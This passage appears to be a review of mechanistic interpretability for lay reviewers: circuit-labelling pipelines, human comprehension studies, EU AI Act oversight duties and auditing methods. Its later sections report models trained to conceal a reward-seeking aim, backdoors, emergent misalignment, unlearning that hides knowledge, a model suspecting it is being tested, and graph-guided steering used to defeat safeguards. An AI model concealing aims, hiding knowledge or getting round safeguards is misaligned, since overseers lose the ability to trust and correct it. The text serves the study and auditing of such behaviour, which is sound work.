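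For comparison, the researchers used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They had a model write a description of each group, then tested each description in two ways. In one test, a model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups made by | Right feature chosen | Right texts chosen |
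|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, using all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The machine-made groups did clearly better on the feature test, but that test favors them because GPT-5 mini formed the groups from feature descriptions, and a model takes the test by matching features to groups using the same kind of description. A person may group two features because of their positions in the graph, which doesn't count toward the score. On the text test, which is less similar to how the groups were made, people's groups and GPT-5 mini's did about equally well.

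The strongest result comes from 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline found a group for the middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas question. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features but the model didn't group them, and in the third the features were missing from the graph. Patel and colleagues confirmed the groups by steering. Suppressing the middle step generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. However, the researchers knew this type of question well, and their instructions to the model include "say California" as an example of a good label.

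Those instructions could cause an auditor to miss a serious problem in a model. The labelling model is given the prompt and the most likely answers, and must drop groups with no clear connection to the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Suppose a model that assesses loans responds to an applicant's probable religion, which the application never mentions. The labelling model might discard that group as irrelevant to credit, even though it is the most important finding in the graph. The labelling model is also told to keep specific and interesting groups, which might prevent this, but Patel and colleagues didn't test such a case.

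Arithmetic shows the limits of the approach. On about 200 addition problems, the pipeline produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 of their labels named an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% named something on the surface of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% were versions of "say a number". Earlier studies had found separate routes for the rough size and the last digit of the answer, but the labels revealed neither. The groups still scored well in a sample of 20 graphs, where a model picked the right feature 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group can still explain very little.

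The pipeline also did worse with neurons than with transcoder features. On the capitals questions it grouped 60.2% of the features but only 21.6% of the neurons, and for a question about Burlington it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept. Or the neurons may have clearer roles than their top-activating texts show, since Arora and colleagues found those texts to be a poor guide in most layers.

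Cheap labels let researchers search for interesting circuits without knowing in advance where to look. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. Another model rated the graphs, and the researchers read the ten most promising and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take the early river features as a sign of planning. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the features might be needed just to produce "Fork".

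### Naming features by rule

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to name features, which makes every label traceable. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and each feature's label depends on where it is most active across them. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seems to respond to "is". On the variations it also responds to "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so its label is "Say (capital)".

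They tested the groups by trying to swap one state for another. For 49 states, they suppressed that state's groups and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model's answer changed to "Austin" in 40 cases, compared with 38 when the Dallas groups came from human annotators and none with random features. They counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked. Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. Swaps succeeded slightly more often for book authors (77.8%), but less often for company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%).

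Swapping is a good test of whether features belong together, but it doesn't test the names people give the groups. If someone renamed the "Texas" group "group 7", the swap would work just as well.

### Sentences with high marks

The last step is to turn the labels into sentences. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) did this for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. It used activation patching to choose six attention heads, then gave their names and attention percentages to a language model and asked for one or two sentences about each prediction. For the example with Mary and John, the explanation was that the model chose "Mary" because head 9.9 gave Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%.

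These sentences scored 99% for quality, while a fixed template scored 60%. The quality score is the average of five checks:

- whether the sentence names specific heads
- whether it gives attention percentages
- whether it gives the model's prediction
- whether it names the indirect object
- whether it names the subject

The template contained no percentages and left out the subject, so it could score at most 60%. A reviewer has no use for a head's number and can't tell whether 66.5% is a lot, but a clearer sentence without these two details would have lost two of the five points. Mahale lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, so nobody knows whether readers would find the high-scoring sentences clearer.

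The evidence that the sentences are faithful is also weak. Mahale combines two measures. Sufficiency adds up the contributions of the heads that the sentence cites, and comprehensiveness is the share of the logit difference that disappears when he ablates them. For the six chosen heads, sufficiency was 100% and comprehensiveness was 22%, which gives

2 × 1.00 × 0.22 / (1.00 + 0.22) = 0.36

Six random heads scored 35.6% on the same combined measure, against 36.0% for the circuit. Their sufficiency was much lower, at 46.7%, but ablating them did slightly more damage than ablating the circuit, probably because backup heads took over when Mahale ablated the name movers. The circuit's sufficiency is also hard to interpret. It was exactly 100% on every prompt, although the same six heads accounted for only 61.4% of the effect under patching.

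A sentence about six random heads could therefore score nearly as well as one about the circuit. It could name its heads, give their percentages and mention both people, and its combined faithfulness would be only 0.4 points lower. The model's confidence wouldn't help a reader tell the two sentences apart either, since it had almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (0.009).

### Scores without a human reader

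These studies score labels using models or checklists. A simulator predicts activity, a judge model matches features to groups, or a rule counts percentages. Ablation and swapping involve no reader, and none of these methods measures whether a person understood the explanation.

A model can use descriptions that most people couldn't understand. *ADAG* keeps the description from which its simulator predicts best. For the "Dallas Texas" group, the chosen input description mentions "specific locations including cities", then lists "hard drinks" and "visited" among its examples. Another chosen description opens with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader". The final summary doesn't show these errors, so a reviewer would see "Dallas Texas" and have no reason to doubt the evidence for it. Arithmetic labels such as "plus sign" are easy to read, but they don't explain how the model added the numbers.

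Bills and colleagues worried that the explainer might find wording that helped the simulator but made no sense to humans, so they asked people to compare explanations. People preferred those with higher scores, which is some evidence that the score tracks readability. But people can prefer an explanation without being able to use it, and the comparison covered descriptions of single neurons, which are much simpler than circuits.

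Making labels more precise could make them harder for reviewers to read. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, quoted by Atkinson and Feucht, argues that explainers could write in a restricted form of English with fewer ambiguities, but that readers would then need special training to understand it, so a programming language might be the better choice. That could work well for researchers, but reviewers, by definition, don't have the training.

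## Can people without interpretability training understand the result?

Most checks on circuit labels use a second model as the reader. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, gave people machine-written explanations of circuits and tested what they understood. Their study is small, but it comes closest to a reviewer's situation.

### ELIA

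ELIA is a web application for examining OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows which words in a prompt influenced each word of the answer. Another compares the model's activity on the prompt with its average activity on known tasks, such as translation. The third draws a circuit of learned features.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images and text as input, writes an explanation on each page. To explain a circuit, it uses a picture of the graph and a summary of the most active features, which it has already labelled based on the tokens that activate them most.

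For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation starts with early features labelled "country capitals" and "article usage", followed by "geographical references" in layer 21 and "country names" in layer 31. It describes the last of these as crucial to producing "Paris". This is easy to follow, but none of the labels mentions France or Paris. The explanation would fit "The capital of Italy is" equally well, so a reader doesn't learn why the model produced "Paris" in particular. The transcoder may be too coarse to provide more detail. It has 512 features per layer, while the one that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million in total.

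ELIA then checks the explanation. Qwen splits its text into separate claims, and a program compares claims about numbers or connections with the stored graph. Qwen checks the vaguer claims itself. In the circuit overviews, 45 of 46 claims passed.

The check mainly tests whether Qwen copied the graph correctly. If the graph has a feature labelled "country names" in layer 31 and the explanation mentions it, the claim passes even if the label is wrong. Some vague claims passed for worse reasons. One was that high activity in the late layers was a sign that the model was confident, which Qwen accepted because late layers generally combine information into a final output. Looking at the probability of "Paris" would have tested the claim directly.

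Eidt and Feldhus also tested the circuits on OLMo-2. Ablating the traced features and paths changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. This is evidence for the graphs, but not for Qwen's descriptions of them.

### Eighteen students

Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most of them novice or intermediate users of language models, spent about an hour with ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Novices averaged 95% correct, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

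The scores are too high to support that conclusion. An average of 95% on nine questions means the average novice got less than half a question wrong. When nearly everyone scores this high, the test can't separate people who understand a circuit well from those who barely do.

Eighteen people are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would have about a 22% chance of finding it statistically significant, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 people. The result is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation (−0.19) to a strong positive one (0.67).

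Nobody used ELIA without the explanations, so the right answers could have come from the text, the graphics, the facilitator or what the students already knew. In interviews, users said the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them, and they frequently relied on the facilitator for context. They found it easier to use a view that isolates one feature and its connections. A reviewer would probably have no facilitator, and a nurse or a loan officer would know less about computing than even the novices in this study.

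### Other tests with human readers

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested people with no formal background in AI, using activation patching instead of traced circuits. Their browser tool shows a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the word the model would predict if it converted its residual stream at that point into logits. A user can drag a cell from the grid for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to the grid for "The Colosseum is in the city of", which changes the second answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

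The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to how transformers work. Afterwards, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens may have taught people less and is unlikely to have taught them much more. PatchLens users still rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using self-ratings in place of a test.

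The questions were about language models in general (for example, whether a confident answer is a correct one) and didn't test whether anyone could interpret a patching result. The study does show that non-experts are willing to experiment, since 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

Drawing conclusions is harder. In an earlier workshop, thirteen philosophy students used a related technique, and one who had found something interesting was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Lincroft and colleagues also point out that learners can't distinguish a patch with no effect, which is informative to a researcher, from a broken tool. Steering the "state" neurons in the Dallas circuit doesn't change the top answer, so a reviewer could have the same problem there.

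People may also feel that they understand more than they do. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explain a model's predictions, for example by how much each input mattered. None of the charts showed circuits. When GPT-5.6 Sol added a written explanation, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. Those with the least experience of such charts gained most. But the study didn't test whether people read the charts more accurately, and a fluent but wrong explanation might have raised both ratings too.

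Studies of single features mostly show how much time and preparation the work takes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test with 21 initial participants, who had to work out what two features in an image model respond to. One responded to bare branches and the other to water. The two together took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, checking the 23 neurons in the Dallas groups would take nearly five hours, and checking all 257 traced neurons more than fifty.

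In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had a two-hour session that included a tutorial and practice before they explored a model's features. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a test of a similar tool with 12 computer science students, all of whom had already taken part in language model research.

Crowdsourced studies have asked larger groups to rate descriptions of neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes several of them for showing raters only the inputs that activated the neuron most. Like a simulator, people can't spot an overly broad label without seeing inputs that the label wrongly covers.

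### The Dallas circuit in three forms

The circuit that Arora and colleagues traced for the Dallas question shows what a reviewer gains and loses when someone simplifies it. In its raw form, it is a list of 257 neurons with scores and edges. Three rows might look like this (the layers match the published groups, but the other numbers are invented):

| Neuron | Token | Score | Strongest edge leads to |
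|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, no. 1204 | "Dallas" | 1.9% | Layer 6, no. 8817 |
| Layer 6, no. 8817 | "Dallas" | 1.4% | Layer 21, no. 3350 |
| Layer 21, no. 3350 | last token | 2.6% | Layer 30, no. 12061 |

A researcher can rerun the trace and compare every number, or ablate any neuron on the list. A reviewer without interpretability training can do neither, and the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the rows. The trace already leaves out neurons below the cutoff, and it doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

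The next form has six labelled groups. With the arrows drawn as in the Haiku diagram, it looks like this:

- Dallas (2 neurons) → Texas (2) → say Austin (3)
- capital (6) → say a capital (4) → say Austin (3)
- state (6)

A reviewer can follow this argument and question it. Anyone who opens the texts behind the "Dallas" label will see that one of its two neurons responds mainly to Houston. The reviewer can also ask for an experiment, such as turning the Texas group down. But the diagram leaves out 91% of the traced neurons and all the scores. It also doesn't show that the researchers expected these groups before looking for them.

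The last form is a two-sentence report:

The model first linked Dallas to Texas, then Texas to its capital, Austin. When researchers changed the activity of its Texas neurons, it gave the capitals of other states.

Anyone can read this, but readers can check little of it. They can confirm in an atlas that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital, but both facts would be true even if the model had simply memorised the answer. The second sentence is better because it describes an experiment that someone could repeat, but it omits how strongly the researchers steered the neurons and whether the model had other ways to reach "Austin".

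Arora and colleagues' later experiment suggests that it did, and a more careful report could use those results:

Switching off a group of neurons for Dallas and Texas cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. The model probably uses the state to find the capital, but it doesn't depend on this group alone.

This version is almost the same length and just as easy to read. It shows the reviewer how much the group mattered, and it doesn't imply that the traced route was the only one.

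### Would a reader notice a false explanation?

Someone could also write that the model chose "Austin" because people mention it with Dallas more often than any other Texan city. That explanation is as fluent as the others, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The best evidence on how people handle such explanations comes from experiments on written reasoning and arguments, none of which involved circuits.

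Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates the step-by-step reasoning that two models had written for simple maths problems. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. The researchers had found the right answers by removing sentences and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time.

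One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the four options stated that distance. Removing that option made no difference, presumably because the problem also stated the distance. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model started a different sentence. This example also shows a limit of the experiment. A change in the next sentence may not affect the answer, so a reader who ignores such changes may still understand the solution. Readers of a circuit diagram don't have to guess which parts influenced which, because the arrows come from measurements, but they could still read too much into the labels.

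Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested more directly whether explanations help people catch errors. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
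|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

The results only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. The written reasoning did help, because it made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The differences for wrong answers are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgments, and the fall to 46.9% is about seven.

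Another of their results is more worrying for circuit reports. Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the written reasoning. Yet a different model had written the arguments after seeing the answers, so the arguments couldn't have described how the first model reached those answers. If reviewers respond the same way, they may prefer an explanation that is easy to follow to an accurate account of a complicated circuit.

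Comparing explanations might help reviewers, but they usually get only one. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a fact-checking experiment. The explanations picked out relevant evidence and showed how it supported the AI's verdict, and people who read them didn't rely on wrong advice any more than people who got no explanation. The paper suggests that evidence makes flaws easier to spot, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive. A circuit report could likewise put the ablation result beside each claim. But most people would need help to judge an ablation, whereas they can judge a quoted passage using ordinary knowledge.

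### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes the question of readability a practical one for companies. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under this article, the people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

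- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

The article calls for overseers to interpret the system's output, which is less demanding than understanding its internal computation. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, so it doesn't require anyone to trace circuits. A company that gave overseers a circuit report would still have to consider automation bias, because a persuasive report could worsen it.

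These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

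Companies still lack detailed technical standards for meeting these duties. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. The others are still in development, so experiments on what overseers can understand could influence them.

### The missing experiment

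None of these studies combined lay reviewers who were given circuits, a group without explanations, and deliberately false circuits. An experiment that combined all three could ask loan officers, nurses or auditors to judge the same set of model decisions in three groups. The first group would see only the prompt and the answer. The second would also get a circuit report with labelled groups and the results of steering. The third would get an explanation that a language model wrote from the prompt and answer alone. If the second group did no better than the third, the circuits would have been no more useful to reviewers than a fluent guess.

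Half of the circuit reports should be false, and participants shouldn't know how many. Researchers could create false reports by swapping two labels or using the circuit from another prompt. They should also include actual mistakes from labelling software, because invented errors may be easier to spot. One example is the "first operand echo" group, which seems to do the opposite of what its name suggests. Before using any report, the researchers should steer the full model to check that the true reports predict its behaviour and the false ones don't.

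The questions should be about the model, not the wording of the report. After reading about Dallas, for example, participants could predict what the model would answer if someone replaced its Texas activity with California activity. They could also say whether they accept the report and which further test they would want. The main result would be the share of true reports they accept minus the share of false reports they accept. If they accepted 80% of the true reports and 75% of the false ones, the difference would be only 5 points, even though they might seem to have understood most of the reports. Researchers should pilot the questions to make sure they are hard enough to avoid the near-perfect scores in the ELIA study.

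The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If one group predicts the model's behaviour correctly 60% of the time and another 70%, about 350 predictions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 35 people per group making ten predictions each, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 70 would be safer. Lincroft and colleagues paid participants $12 for a one-hour study. At that rate, three groups of 70 would cost about $2,500, though professionals would cost more.

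Afterwards, the researchers should tell participants which reports were false. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people who saw correct AI advice with wrong explanations picked up faulty reasoning and kept using it later, without the AI.

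## Does circuit evidence help a reviewer judge a model correctly?

A reviewer can understand every word of a circuit report and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. Arora and colleagues' experiment on Llama's advice about leftover pills shows how. Without steering, 28% of the replies were harmful. These are the results of steering five of the 20 groups, with the labels that ADAG gave them:

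| Label | Neurons | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

"Pills safety redirect" does what its name suggests, since removing it took away something that had pushed the model towards safe advice. The name "Ridiculous-to-introductory" makes little sense unless the reader knows that the group responds to the word "ridiculous", but it wouldn't seriously mislead anyone.

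The label "urgent medication reminders" could mislead a reviewer who wants to recommend switching this group off as a fix. Doing so produced no harmful or incoherent replies, and from the label a reviewer would expect the only side effect to be fewer reminders to take medicine. But Arora and colleagues think the group is responsible for following instructions in general, at least on this prompt. If they are right, the fix could stop the model from doing what users ask. Their test wouldn't reveal this, because the judge model only checked whether each reply was harmful and whether it was coherent. The label is also inconsistent, since the researchers call the same group "medical pronouns" in their text. Finding no harmful replies out of 50 is also still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which is high for advice about pills.

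The last two labels are more misleading. Most readers would take "medication safety deflection" for a safeguard, yet switching off that part of the circuit removed the harmful replies. (The label could also mean "deflects safety concerns", which would fit the result.) "Unsafe pill advice framing" sounds like a cause of the problem, but switching that part off doubled the share of harmful replies, so a reviewer who ordered its removal because of its name would have made the model more dangerous.

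Attribution scores don't reliably show whether a group makes replies more or less harmful either. Arora and colleagues compared each group's score with the share of harmful replies across the reworded prompts they had traced. For the first two groups in the table, the correlations were −0.70 and 0.71, and steering confirmed the direction. For the other three, switching the group off had the opposite effect to the one the correlation suggested. "Medication safety deflection", for example, scored higher on the safer wordings (−0.57), but switching it off made harmful replies less common. One possible reason is that the trace starts from the first word of the reply, so the scores measure what produced that word, while the harm comes later. Another is that rewording a prompt changes many groups at once.

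A reviewer should therefore trust the steering results over both the labels and the scores. Some of the same information was available without a circuit. Chowdhury and colleagues, who found the prompt, had already shown that its harmful rate ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the wording, and anyone can delete a word and run the prompt again. The circuit adds a short list of words worth deleting, which could save a lot of work on a fifty-page prompt but would save little on one of a few sentences.

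### Did the model know the right answer?

Tracing can help more when the output is ambiguous. In *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They then added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers), which is about chance.

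A reviewer who saw only these answers could explain them in at least two ways. The threat might have left the model unable to identify the right option. Or the model might still have been able to identify it, but something kept it out of the reply. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model, because the second explanation means the model can give wrong answers to questions it is able to answer.

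The researchers examined the attention heads by multiplying out queries and keys. They found that harm-detection features on the key side combined with refusal features on the query side to lower the model's attention to the correct option. One refusal feature accounted for most of this effect. When they steered against it, accuracy rose to 93%, or 120 questions.

The recovery alone would be weak evidence for the second explanation. Suppressing a refusal feature might make the model behave as if nobody had mentioned harm, and it would then answer correctly whatever had gone wrong before. The finding about attention is more specific because it identifies the step where the model lost the right answer. A trace with frozen attention, such as the one Arora and colleagues use, could easily have missed that step. Goel and colleagues' note is preliminary, and its publishers ask readers to treat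 it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

### Agents that read the graph

Few reviewers could carry out such an analysis themselves. *Circuit Oracle*, which Tan, Kabir and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the job to a team of AI agents. A user asks a question in plain English, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?", and the agents follow the edges of an attribution graph from node to node until they can answer. The agents are ordinary language models with no extra training. For each kind of question, they get written instructions and some tools, such as one for steering transcoder features.

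Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In the first, the agents had to detect spurious features in the circuit of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe meant to identify people's professions might rely on whether the text says "he" or "she". In the second, the agents had to find a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at without saying, as in the game of taboo. The third tested whether interventions suggested by the graph could defeat a model's safeguards.

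On every task, the system did about as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. This is encouraging because one system matched several specialised ones. But where the results were only comparable, the graph didn't improve accuracy, and a reviewer could have used the simpler method. The tasks are also only stand-ins for real reviews. The agents know that a taboo model has one secret word to find, whereas a reviewer looking at a loan decision doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

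Handing the reading to an agent adds a further risk. If the agent starts from the label "unsafe pill advice framing" and accepts it without checking, it will give a confident but wrong answer, and the reviewer won't see the label that caused the mistake. Agents can also steer the model, so they could check each label before relying on it. A reviewer should ask for the result of that check along with the answer.

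### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask auditors who haven't been told about the flaw to find it. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can check the auditors' verdicts, which is rarely possible with real decisions.

Marks and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with human auditors in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward, and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The experiment shows that access helps, but not how much of the success came from looking inside the model, because searching the training data also helped. The teams' tool for looking inside the model was a sparse autoencoder, which supplies features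 but doesn't trace how one affects the next. The auditors were researchers, so the result is weak evidence about how reviewers without training would do.

AI agents can repeat such an audit many times, which makes it easier to compare tools. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models that had been finetuned (trained further) on a narrow subject. They ran the original and finetuned models on unrelated text and calculated the difference in their activity. This difference was readable even in the first few tokens. Adding it to the model's activity during writing produced text resembling the finetuning material.

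An agent with these differences was more than twice as good as agents that could only prompt the model at identifying the purpose of the finetuning. The method uses subtraction alone and doesn't require a circuit or knowledge of which neurons or heads produced the change. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. When they mixed ordinary text into the finetuning data, most of the trace disappeared, so auditors may find much less in a model that a company has trained on varied data.

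Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours in individual neurons. They compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, using three kinds of deliberately flawed model:

- models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger
- models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour in general
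- models that have undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it

They used the comparison to find neurons behind the trained behaviours and to build auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that finetuning reuses neurons' existing functions. If this holds generally, neuron labels written for one version of a model could remain useful to reviewers after an update.

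Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, sometimes through a mechanism much like a backdoor. A reviewer needs internal evidence to catch this, because a company could truthfully report that its model now fails a test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's answers wouldn't show whether the knowledge was gone.

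Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. So neurons are useful without extra training, but someone who already has labelled examples may do better with a classifier. These lists of neurons show which parts of the model changed, but because they aren't circuits, they don't show how those parts led to an answer.

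All of these methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity, and comparing two versions requires this access for each. A regulator or hospital that uses a commercial chatbot usually lacks this access, so it would have to rely on the company's own report or on an outside evaluator that the company gives access to.

### Models that put activity into words

Researchers also train language models to take in another model's internal activity and describe it in ordinary sentences instead of a diagram. These descriptions are much easier to read than a circuit, and no one has to group neurons or write labels.

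Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in late 2025, answer questions about a model's internal activity. They are trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received. Predictive concept decoders, which Huang and colleagues proposed at about the same time, first reduce the activity to a small number of active concepts and answer from those alone, so a reader can at least see which concepts an answer was based on. Two of ADAG's four developers, Steinhardt and Schwettmann, also worked on the concept decoders.

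These tools have to learn from cases where researchers know what the activity contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. The first turns the activity h at one token into a short text. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild h from it, giving ĥ. Training rewards texts from which the second copy can rebuild the activity well. The researchers measure this as

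score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. After a first stage in which the copies learn from summaries of texts, the score is 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A score of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the statements in a text are true. For a passage about a royal dynasty, the text may name a king the passage never mentions. The reward probably does little to discourage this, because a text with the right dynasty and the wrong king still lets the second copy rebuild most of the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the texts usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They read the texts for repeated themes. A reviewer who doesn't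 know to do this might well pick out the most specific claim, because specific claims sound better informed.

Even so, the texts have helped in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When it replied to one in Russian, the texts suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, which might have explained the reply, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The clue from the texts led them to faulty training data that confirmed the suspicion. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

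The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents and had them investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' experiment. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without seeing the training data, which an outside auditor may never get.

Some uses are harder to check. The texts sometimes indicate that Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Nobody can look up whether this is true, so the researchers compared how often such texts appear. They were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. But one would expect the same pattern if the tool were only responding to the artificial style of test prompts, whether or not that style affected what Claude did.

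A description of the activity at one token is weaker than a circuit mainly because it doesn't show what caused the activity or what the activity affected later. For example, the description could accurately mention Texas even if the model had answered "Austin" from memory. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises the related objections that one can't trace which part of the activity led to the explanation, and that the model writing the explanation may invent the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor.

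Interventions can partly fill the gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text for the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the other details to match, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. They also support the claims in their case studies with other methods, including attribution graphs. Combining methods this way seems sensible, because reading a text is a quick way to form a suspicion, and tracing and steering can test it before it is presented to a reviewer as a finding.

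### What the laboratories are betting on

The companies that did much of the work on circuits have become less interested in complete circuits. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could test on current models. They recommend choosing a measurable task, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when those fail. The advice carries some weight because its authors include Conmy, who automated circuit discovery, and Nanda, who helped develop RelP.

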